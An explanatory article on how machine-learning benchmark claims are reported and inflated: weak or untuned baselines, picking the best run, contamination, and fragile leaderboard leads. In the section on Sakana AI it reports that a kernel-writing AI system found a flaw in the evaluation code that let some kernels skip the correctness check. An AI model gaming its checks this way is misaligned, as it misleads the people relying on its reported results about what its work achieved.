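# Reporting standards for benchmark claims: baselines, compute, runtime, memory, sensitivity and failure analysis

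## What a benchmark claim says, and why one best score is weak evidence

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared test for comparing methods, made up of a set of tasks, the correct answers, and a rule that turns a system's outputs into a score. In ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the score is the percentage it gets right. MMLU, which plays a similar role for language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark's creators normally split its data into a training set, which researchers can use however they like, and a test set, which in principle they use only at the end, to score the finished method.

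A benchmark claim states that one method or model is better than others because it scored higher on a benchmark test. It usually leads with a single headline score, and very often with the phrase "state of the art" (SOTA), meaning the best result so far. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the "iron rule" of machine learning is that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, counted the phrase in the abstracts of accepted papers at six large AI conferences. In 2025, the share of abstracts using it ranged from about 20% at ACL, a language processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

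*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a method is state of the art only relative to conditions such as a dataset, a metric, a resource limit and a date. It sets out five claims, from weakest to strongest, each of which needs new evidence: the submitted outputs got a certain score; the method beat named rivals under matched conditions; the new idea caused the gain; the gain survives on other data; and the field has got better at the real task. A leaderboard (a public table that ranks submissions by score) normally establishes the first two at most, so a reader who concludes from "state of the art" that the new idea works is assuming the third.

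The jump is risky because a score belongs to a whole setup, and the new idea is only one part of it. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far the model moves at each update. They also choose a seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, for instance the order in which the model sees its training examples. Change the seed and the score moves a little. Language models that carry out long tasks need a scaffold as well: the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn a model into an agent. The harness is the software that presents the tasks and scores the results. (Some organisations, including ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, use "harness" for the scaffold too.)

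### Rival explanations of a gain

Suppose a new method scores 92% where the best earlier one scored 90%. The new idea may well explain the two-point gain, but six other factors could also explain it, and several of them can contribute at once.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What a good report gives |
|---|---|---|
| A better method | The new idea itself raised the score | Baselines, and an ablation: a rerun with the new component removed |
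| More tuning | The developers tried 200 configurations of their own method and ran the rival at its default settings | The tuning budget of every method, in configurations tried or compute spent |
| More compute | The model was larger, trained for longer, or had more attempts at each task | Training compute, runtime, memory, and the inference budget: what the system may spend per task when tested |
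| More or leaked data | The training data held more problems of the same kind, or the test items themselves | Data sources and a check for overlap with the test set |
| A friendlier harness | The scoring software or the scaffold happened to suit one system | Versions and settings of both, plus a failure analysis that looks at individual cases |
| Chance | One method drew a lucky seed or a lucky set of items | Repeated runs, error bars and a sensitivity analysis |
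| Selection | The developers made many runs and reported the highest | The number of runs, all their scores, and a fresh test of the chosen one |

A baseline is a method used for comparison with the new one. Two are worth including: a compact standard baseline and the strongest prior variant. The compact standard baseline is a simple, well-known method that takes little compute and that anything new ought to beat. The strongest prior variant is the best earlier method, in its best available version and properly tuned. If both are missing, readers can't tell whether a two-point gain is an improvement over existing methods.

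*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists the failure to identify the sources of gains among four bad habits of the field. Typically, researchers propose several changes at once and run no ablation, so readers think every change is needed when only one may have produced the gain. The researchers appear to have done extra work, although they stopped too early. In one example, a series of newer architectures seemed to improve on the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, until another team tuned all the models equally well and the LSTM performed best. However, the paper describes ablation as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and sometimes impractical because of the compute required.

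Training data has become harder to rule out since then as an explanation for a high score, because language models train on huge collections of web text that may contain the test. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, looked at 30 models and found that the developers of just nine reported on overlap. Four of the nine had released their training data, so anyone could check for overlap, and the other five had published their method and statistics. Ordinary methods are enough for such a check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

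A developer can train a model on a lot of material that resembles the test without including any test items, so an overlap check finds nothing. This isn't cheating, but it gives the model more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such practice may explain why one family of models seems superior to another.

Mundane details of the evaluation harness can change a score. If the harness accepts "B" but marks "The answer is B" as wrong, a model that answers in full sentences loses points it would have kept with other software.

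### The arithmetic of picking the best run

Selection is the least intuitive item in the table, and a short calculation shows how large it can get. Take a test with 164 items, the size of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. Take a method with a true accuracy of 90%, meaning that it would get 90% right over an endless supply of similar items. On any particular 164 it will do somewhat better or worse. The standard error, which is the typical size of that wobble, is

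√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. The gain from 90% to 92% in the earlier example is smaller than that.

Now let a developer build ten variants, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and suppose that their errors are independent, as they would be if each variant faced its own fresh set of 164 items. The ten scores average about 90%. But the developer reports the highest. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and 1.54 × 2.34 is about 3.6. So the headline score should come out near 93.6% for a method worth 90%. (The bell curve is an approximation. The exact binomial calculation gives 3.4 points, since scores near the 100% ceiling have less room above them than below.)

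The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. By the same approximation, it is 1.3 points for the best of two, 2.7 for the best of five and 4.4 for the best of twenty. Test set size matters much more. ImageNet's validation set, which most papers report on, has 50,000 images, so a method with 76% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the excess for the best of ten is only 0.3 points.

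*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that picking the model that did best makes its observed performance too high on average and invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. In 2018, D. Sculley and colleagues borrowed the phrase for a short position paper, which argued more broadly that empirical rigour in machine learning might not have kept up with the pace of new results. They gave examples where this had slowed progress.

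In practice, developers usually test all ten variants on the same items, which reduces the effect. Some items are easy for every variant and some are hard for every variant, so if the 164 items happen to be easier than average, all ten scores tend to rise together. That shared rise gives the developer no extra variation to select from. Only the error specific to each variant contributes to the excess in the best score. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

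*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both members of a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies that ρ is about 0.6, which reduces the excess in the example from 3.6 points to about 2.3. The excess may be even smaller for ten variants of a single model, because they are probably more alike than 66 classifiers with different designs.

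The calculation could also understate the error, because it assumes that the developer fixed the ten variants in advance. In real projects, people look at the last score and adjust the next attempt. Mania and colleagues show that with k models chosen before anyone sees the test, the error to guard against grows roughly as √(log k / n). A developer who exploits earlier scores can in the worst case push it to √(k/n), which is far larger when k is large. They found nothing like the worst case on ImageNet, which they attribute to similarity between models.

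It is reasonable for a developer to pick the best of ten variants. But it is misleading to report the winning score as if it came from a single attempt and compare it with the score of a rival that had only one. If the rival had also had ten attempts, the boosts from picking the best score would roughly cancel, which is one reason reports should state tuning budgets.

Companies do select in this way. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard had let a handful of companies test many variants in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.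 The paper's first recommendation was to keep every submitted score public permanently.

### How often a first place holds up

Many benchmarks now average over a set of tasks, so a lead may also be weak because it rests on only a few of them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed this with SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible choices of four tasks, six of some 55 models came first at least once.

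Oh's study, from May 2026, is a wider test of the same worry. It covers ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025. On each one Oh took the top 20 models (14 on the two for time series) and compared every pair. In each pair one model has the better average, which is the usual ground for calling it superior. Oh then checked three further properties that readers tend to assume:

- **Size.** Take the leader's advantage on each task. The mean of these advantages, divided by their standard deviation across tasks, should exceed 0.2, which by convention is a small effect.
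- **Consistency.** The leader should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability.** It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to wipe out the lead.

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Tasks | Pairs that fail at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 39% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% |
| Open VLM | Vision-language models | 29 | 42% |
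| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena, binary | Tables of data | 30 | 61% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Tables of data | 8 | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | Tables of data | 13 | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Time series | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Time series | 72 | 75% |

Oh says that at least one property fails in more than half of top-model comparisons. This is narrowly true, at 52% of all 1,702 pairs. On four of the ten boards, including both for language models, most pairs passed on every property. The ten boards come from only seven projects, since TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. The last two rows use the same models and data but measure error differently, which moves the failure rate from 62% to 75%. Squaring the errors lets one odd dataset dominate the average.

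The stability check is harsh because it removes the tasks that most favour the leader. Its meaning also depends on how many tasks a leaderboard has. With eight tasks, a pair fails if removing a single task reverses the order, while with 57 it can fail after the removal of as many as eleven. A low win rate may also only mean that a benchmark mixes unlike things, a question Oh leaves to benchmark designers.

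Still, the result is hard to dismiss for the comparisons people care about most, those between leading models. On all ten boards the gap between first and second place was under 2% of the score, and on HELM MMLU it was 0.08%. The failure rate on HELM MMLU was highest among the top ten models, and it stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. A model with a narrow lead passes if it wins on nearly every task, while a model with a large lead can fail if that lead comes from two or three outlying tasks.

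Oh accepts that averages help to find good models, and someone choosing a model might say they need nothing more. Oh objects only to the stronger language. "Ranks first on this benchmark", with the win rate beside it, would be accurate and would require no new experiments.

### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of them but still defends them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. This should have made the scores meaningless, yet the field clearly advanced. Hardt investigates why in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). A large part of his answer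 is that models keep their order from one dataset to another, even though their scores do not carry over.

The main evidence is a replication of ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images. They went back to the same source, Flickr, and had paid workers check the images much as the original team had done. Then they ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which would undo about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed, and the new scores followed the old ones along a straight line:

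new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope was above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, giving a slope below 1. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the slope was 1.69.

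The team traced the drop in accuracy mainly to slightly harder images. When they instead picked the images that the workers had agreed on most, accuracy was 2 points above the original level. A detail of data cleaning could move scores by about 14 points, so a reader can learn very little from "83% on ImageNet" alone.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, with different classes and noisy web images that no human labelled. They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

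This is good evidence for claims that one design is better than another when the gap is large. The nine architectures score from 57% to 85% on ImageNet. In the replication by Recht and colleagues, AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, ranked 64th on both the old test and the new one.

Small gains may not carry over to a new test set. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new one, while the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, with a margin of error of nearly one point either way. Many state-of-the-art claims rest on leads similar to the 0.4 points that separated these models on the old test.

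The argument also gives little support to comparisons with unequal budgets. Salaudeen and Hardt gave every architecture the same budget for tuning and training so that differences in effort could not explain the result. Recht and colleagues mostly tested published models as they were. A model that leads because of heavier tuning or more data will probably stay ahead on new images too, so a replicated ranking does not show why the model leads.

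Hardt does not extend the defence to today's language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly unknown data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more material relevant to the test. And when a benchmark averages over many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. For the first problem, he favours training every model on the same material for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Many of the benchmarks had originally ranked the models differently, and the training brought the rankings into much closer agreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with a method that needs no separate training data. On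 GSM8K and MathQA, two collections of maths word problems, the models' rankings differed substantially before the adjustment and were much more alike after it.

The adjusted ranking, however, compares what models could do after equal preparation, while a customer who uses a model as sold gets whatever preparation its developer gave it.

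## Choosing baselines: a simple standard method and the strongest earlier one

A claimed gain is the difference between two scores, and researchers usually put far more work into the new method's score than into the baseline's. Comparing the new method with a simple standard one tests whether the added complexity was needed. If a textbook method that runs in minutes does as well as a large neural network, the results don't justify the network. A comparison with the strongest earlier method is also needed to show progress, since a new method can be far better than the textbook one and still worse than something published five years earlier.

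A paper can pass one test and fail the other. Both cases appear in an audit of recommender systems, which use people's past choices to suggest films or articles. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reran published neural recommenders alongside simple methods, most of which suggest items similar to those a user already has or items liked by similar users.

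| New method and measure | New method | Best simple method | Other earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE: share of a user's hidden articles that appear in the top 50 | 7.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% (CDL, neural) |
| NeuMF: share of users whose hidden film appears in the top 10 | 71.2% | 67.2% | 71.6% (SLIM, linear) |

CVAE, from 2018, beat its neural predecessor CDL in every comparison, but this apparent progress did not hold up against a simple method. NeuMF, from 2017, clearly beat the simple methods on a film dataset, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, did slightly better than NeuMF, which weakens the case for NeuMF's complexity.

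CDL was not the strongest earlier method, because the simple one beat it too. Nobody can be sure which earlier method is the strongest, and a simple baseline is an easy way to catch a wrong guess. If the guess were certain to be right, the simple baseline would in principle be redundant, since a method that beats the strongest earlier one also beats everything simpler. A simple baseline also puts the gain in proportion. If the simple method scores 88%, the best earlier one 90% and the new one 92%, then all the complexity added since the simple method has raised the score by four points.

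### Finding the source of a gain

Baselines show whether a method improves the score, and an ablation helps show which of its components produced the gain. The drop in score after removing a component, or replacing it with something cruder, measures what that component contributed in the presence of the others.

Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, compared a simple baseline with an AI system that speeds up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. In the AI system, a language model proposes edits, and the system times each result and keeps the edits that help. For the baseline, Chen replaced the language model with a program that picked at random from five ready-made edits, keeping the same task and limit of 20 attempts. The baseline's best kernel took 2.47 milliseconds, against 2.48 and 2.50 in two runs with the language model, so the model gave no measurable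 improvement in final speed.

The language model did produce more kernels that worked and could be timed, 11 and 14 compared with only 3 from the 20 random attempts. Chen attributes the tie in speed to luck, because the first random draw happened to be the one edit that mattered, and that edit left almost no room for improvement. We can't learn much about the model's value on harder tasks from an ablation on a task like this.

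Ablations can also mislead when components overlap. Suppose a system scores 80% without components A and B, and 90% with either or both. Removing either one from the full system doesn't change the score, so a reader might conclude that both are useless. Only a run without both would show the ten-point drop. Even perfect ablations can't replace a baseline, because every part of a system can improve it while the full system still loses to a simpler method.

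### Recommendation: simple methods often win

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that used deep learning to produce lists of recommendations, and found 18. When code or data was missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days, but they could reproduce only seven papers. For these they used the original code and the settings reported as best. They searched 35 configurations for each simple baseline.

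Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than a simple method. On one dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best. It put the hidden item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method under test. Another neural method, SpectralCF, beat every simple baseline by a wide margin on the data split its developers had published. The auditors noticed that popular films were strangely over-represented in that test set. When they made new random splits using the procedure described in the paper, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films.

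The one exception was Mult-VAE, which beat the best simple method by 10% to 20%. Its lead over SLIM was much smaller. On the Netflix data, it beat SLIM on some measures and was marginally behind on others.

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* and similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

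These audits also have weaknesses. The first one ran several simple methods and checked whether any won, which gives the simple side some of the advantage of picking the best of many. Some of the winning margins were also tiny, such as 68.9% against 68.7%. The results are therefore better evidence that the neural methods were not superior than that they were worse. That is enough to overturn the neural papers' claims of superiority.

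### Fluid equations: faster than what?

Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change in space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and compute an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers say that a neural network can solve these equations much faster.

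McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison between a neural network and a standard solver. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the equation in question. The first condition matters because researchers often train the network on the output of a very accurate solver, then time the network against that same solver, even though the network's answers are less accurate. If less accurate answers are acceptable, the standard solver can also use a coarser grid, which can make it orders of magnitude faster.

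The two physicists found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on a fluid problem. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one condition, 14 made a fair comparison and two were doubtful. They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. Seven results reversed. The other three gains survived but shrank. Five of the ten show the range:

| Problem | Original result | Against a stronger baseline |
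|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Another method for the same equations | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation in one dimension | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Advection in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

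McGreivy and Hakim did not choose the ten papers at random. They mostly picked highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79% is more reliable, although it rests on the judgement of two people. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique they regard as already known to be slower than standard solvers, and including it would hardly have made the field look better.

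Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. A reader who sees "10,000 times faster" in this literature should therefore first suspect a weak baseline.

### Predicting what a gene does

Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. Several groups have built foundation models, large networks trained on data from up to tens of millions of cells, partly to predict these results without running the experiment. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the seven did better. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple method that beat the best deep-learning ones, in *Simple controls exceed best deep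 learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

*Systema* suggests a reason. It tested three well-known prediction methods on ten datasets against plain averages, and the averages did about as well. The simplest of these averages, the "perturbed mean", predicts the mean of all the altered cells in the training data, whichever single gene is switched off. If that does well, much of the score must come from changes that nearly all the experiments share.

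This result is evidence about the test as well as the models. Someone looking for a drug target wants to know how the effects of switching off different genes differ, and the perturbed mean is useless for that because it makes the same prediction whichever gene is switched off. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, but it treats the question of whether they are better overall as unsettled. It recommends that researchers choose the measure according to how the predictions will be used. That seems right, provided they choose it before seeing which models it favours, since otherwise they could pick whichever measure gives the best result.

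On a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that the calibration matched or beat the deep models on four datasets.

### Images, forecasts and tables

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods, but when Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested the methods in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), they found improvements that were "marginal at best". In long-range forecasting, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023) that a one-layer linear model could beat several elaborate neural models. Papers on newer designs soon claimed the best results. In *There Are No Champions in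 Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Brigato and colleagues retested the leading models and found that small changes to the setup altered which one looked best.

The newer methods have done better on tables of data, such as customer records, where for years the method to beat was boosted decision trees. These combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Erickson and colleagues (2025), who built the *TabArena* leaderboard that appears in Oh's study, found that neural networks had caught up with the trees when given more time and combined in groups. Foundation models for tables did best on the smaller datasets. Because the trees were a strong, well-tuned baseline, these results are much better evidence of progress than a win over a weak one.

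### Speed-ups and the slow starting point

A speed-up is the baseline's running time divided by the new method's, so a slower baseline produces a larger speed-up without any change to the new method. In an example from Chen, a kernel that an AI system wrote during a search was 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft, but 2.03 times faster than the better version the search had started from.

Say the finished kernel takes 1 millisecond. The naive draft then takes 10.6 and the honest baseline 2.03. The draft is about 5.2 times slower than the honest baseline, and

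10.6 ≈ 5.2 × 2.03.

The factor of 2.03 came from the search, while the factor of 5.2 came entirely from choosing a bad file to compare with. Both ratios were measured correctly, so checking the timing would not reveal the problem.

The same thing has happened to KernelBench, a popular benchmark that gives a language model 250 pieces of code written in PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, and asks it for faster kernels. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard baseline left TF32 switched off. This common hardware feature is a number format that lets recent Nvidia chips multiply matrices much faster, and one line of code turns it on. They turned it on and added hidden tests to catch kernels that worked only on the original inputs. With both changes, the measured speed of kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they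 tested in May 2026, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

They also changed the baseline and the tests separately. On problems that chain several operations, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's result from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. On single operations the hidden tests mattered more, lowering its result from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed.

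Although the average was 0.88, GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the single operations. One possible objection to the new baseline is that TF32 drops some digits of precision, so it does slightly easier work than a generated kernel that keeps them all. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss negligible for running neural networks. TF32 is also available to everyone who uses PyTorch on such a chip, so a developer deciding whether to adopt a new kernel would compare it with PyTorch using TF32.

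### What happened at Sakana

In February 2025, Sakana AI advertised that its "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes kernels, could deliver speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce them. The news site Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that the company then admitted its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

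Chen cites a later drop in average speed-up, from 3.13 to 1.49, as a public case of the weak-baseline problem in which "the code did not change". Both numbers come from *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, by Sakana's own researchers (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their system averaged 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. After they removed nearly 90 tasks that they considered contaminated, the average over the rest was 1.49.

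So the second number is an average over fewer tasks, not a comparison of the same kernels with a better baseline. Chen's broader point still holds, because the researchers, using the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, flagged most of the discarded tasks for inefficient PyTorch code. One such task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row of the other matrix by one number, but the PyTorch baseline did the full matrix multiplication, and the AI's kernel was 51 times faster. Other tasks had a different fault, such as an output that was nearly the same whatever the input, so a kernel could skip the work and still pass. Weak baselines therefore explain only part of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49.

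### How weak baselines spread

Weak baselines usually spread to later papers because researchers reuse the same datasets, measures and competing methods to keep their results comparable. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers who reuse experimental designs also reuse their weak baselines without questioning them. They also note that many deep-learning papers compare their method only with other deep-learning methods.

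Later papers adopted NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one of its two original datasets and SLIM, a linear model from 2011, beat it on the other. If each new neural method beats the last by 2%, every comparison can be accurately reported while all of the methods still perform worse than SLIM. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress".

Researchers also copy settings. The developers of another recommender, MCRec, took the settings for two of its rivals from earlier papers instead of choosing them for the new data. The audit found that a simple nearest-neighbour method beat MCRec on every measure. (Unequal tuning is common enough that the next section deals with it separately.)

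Copied scores cause trouble even when a paper is open about them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with Sakana's by copying Sakana's published speed-ups. Sakana measured those against PyTorch 2.5.1, while the newer work used a 2.10 version, different supporting libraries and a different way of timing. The paper discloses all this and screens out Sakana kernels that gamed the test, but the two sets of speed-ups are still relative to different baselines. If PyTorch itself got faster between the versions, a speed-up of 2 over the old one may be less impressive than a speed-up of 2 over the new one.

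Sometimes a paper includes a stronger comparison, but readers miss it. McGreivy and Hakim found three papers that reported the result against a weak baseline in the abstract and the result against a stronger baseline later in the text.

### Cost, missing code and new ideas

Researchers have reasons for leaving out strong baselines, and some of the reasons are good.

The most common objection is the compute required, which carries little weight for simple baselines. In the kernel case, Zhang and colleagues only had to time PyTorch again with one setting changed and run the existing kernels on more inputs, without generating any new answers from the models. For fluid equations, the fair baseline often takes less compute than the unfair one because it runs on a coarser grid. Rerunning the strongest earlier method can take much longer. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues report that tuning a neural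 recommender could take days or weeks even on a small dataset, and a full rerun may be infeasible for a large language model. Copying the published score is then defensible, as long as the paper discloses this and doesn't base its claim on a small difference.

Missing code is a more serious obstacle. If experienced auditors who wrote to the authors could reproduce only seven of 18 papers, an ordinary research team can't be expected to rerun everything. McGreivy and Hakim instead ask authors who cannot run a rival method to explain why. Those authors can still claim to be "better than the three methods we could run", which is a respectable result, but they should not claim "state of the art". Missing code does not excuse leaving out a simple baseline, because a competent team can usually write one itself.

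The most interesting objection is that a new idea may deserve publication before it beats the strongest earlier method. The earlier method may have had years of refinement by many people, and the new one a few months of work by a single team, so a narrow loss is weak evidence against the idea. If reviewers insist on better results, researchers with promising but immature work must either give up or choose a weaker baseline.

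McGreivy and Hakim agree with most of this. They say that failing to beat a baseline should not get a paper rejected, but failing to make a fair comparison should. Current incentives work the other way. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for differential equations, they found 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results and none mentioned only bad ones. An author who adds a strong baseline and loses to it therefore risks a bad review. One remedy they suggest is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone runs the experiments and promises to publish the results whatever they are, so that authors have no reason to prefer a weak baseline.

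## Giving every method the same tuning effort

Even the strongest earlier method makes a weak baseline if nobody has tuned it. Developers tune mostly by trial and error. They pick a configuration of hyperparameters, train the model, score it on a validation set (data held back from training) and try again. The best score tends to rise with the number of configurations they try. Some of the rise is luck from picking the highest of many noisy scores, as with the ten equally good variants earlier, but some also comes from real improvement, because a longer search is more likely to find a better configuration.

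A score therefore reflects both the method and the search used to tune it. Anyone who applies the method to new data will have to tune it again. If the method takes 200 attempts to reach 92%, a user who can make only five should expect a lower score, and might do better with a method that is easier to tune.

### The expected best score after n trials

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this that needs no extra experiments. Suppose developers have tried configurations at random and kept every validation score. Call the score of one random configuration V. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtract the probability that all n are below v, and the remainder is the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

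E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the observed scores, and each probability is simply the share of observed scores at or below v, or below v.

Suppose method A's five trials scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78, and method B's scored 60, 65, 73, 79 and 82. For A with n = 5, the chance that the best score is 78 is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or 0.672. The chance that it is 76 is (4/5)⁵ − (3/5)⁵, or 0.250, and the three lower scores share the remaining 0.078. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives an expected best score of 77.2.

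| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| 5 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

A is the better choice for someone with time for only one attempt, and B is better for anyone with time for more. Readers couldn't see this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 78 and 82.

B's expected best after five trials is 80.5, although the best of its five was 82, because the formula models five fresh draws from the observed scores, with repeats allowed. About a third of the time, the 82 is never drawn. Since every draw comes from the observed scores, the curve never rises above the observed best, and developers can't use it to predict what a larger budget would have achieved. The formula also assumes random search. If a developer looks at each result and adjusts the next attempt by hand, the scores are no longer independent draws and the formula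 doesn't apply.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random tuning trials each for logistic regression, a standard linear method, and a small neural network on a task that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. The best accuracy was 40.5% for the neural network and 39.8% for logistic regression.

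They also retested an earlier paper's advice about ELMo, a pretrained language model. Users could either freeze ELMo or train it further for each task, and the paper had recommended freezing it. In the new experiments, that advice held for budgets between about six hours and a day. Under two hours, older and simpler word vectors did better than ELMo in either form, and with ten days, further training did best.

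The same method can estimate how much tuning went into an old result. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, it took about 55 random trials, or 18 days on one GPU, before the expected best score matched the published one. The original paper reported no such search, and Dodge and colleagues suspect the score came from a mixture of intuition and extensive manual tuning. Another paper compared four models, including a new one of its own, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of trials required to match its published scores ranged from 2 for the simplest model to 20 for the new one.

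A comparison with unequal tuning budgets still supports its claim if the method with the smaller budget wins, since more tuning would only have widened the lead. If the method with the larger budget wins, readers can't tell whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference. Readers need both budgets to know which case applies, but papers rarely reported them in 2018. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from that year's EMNLP, a language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

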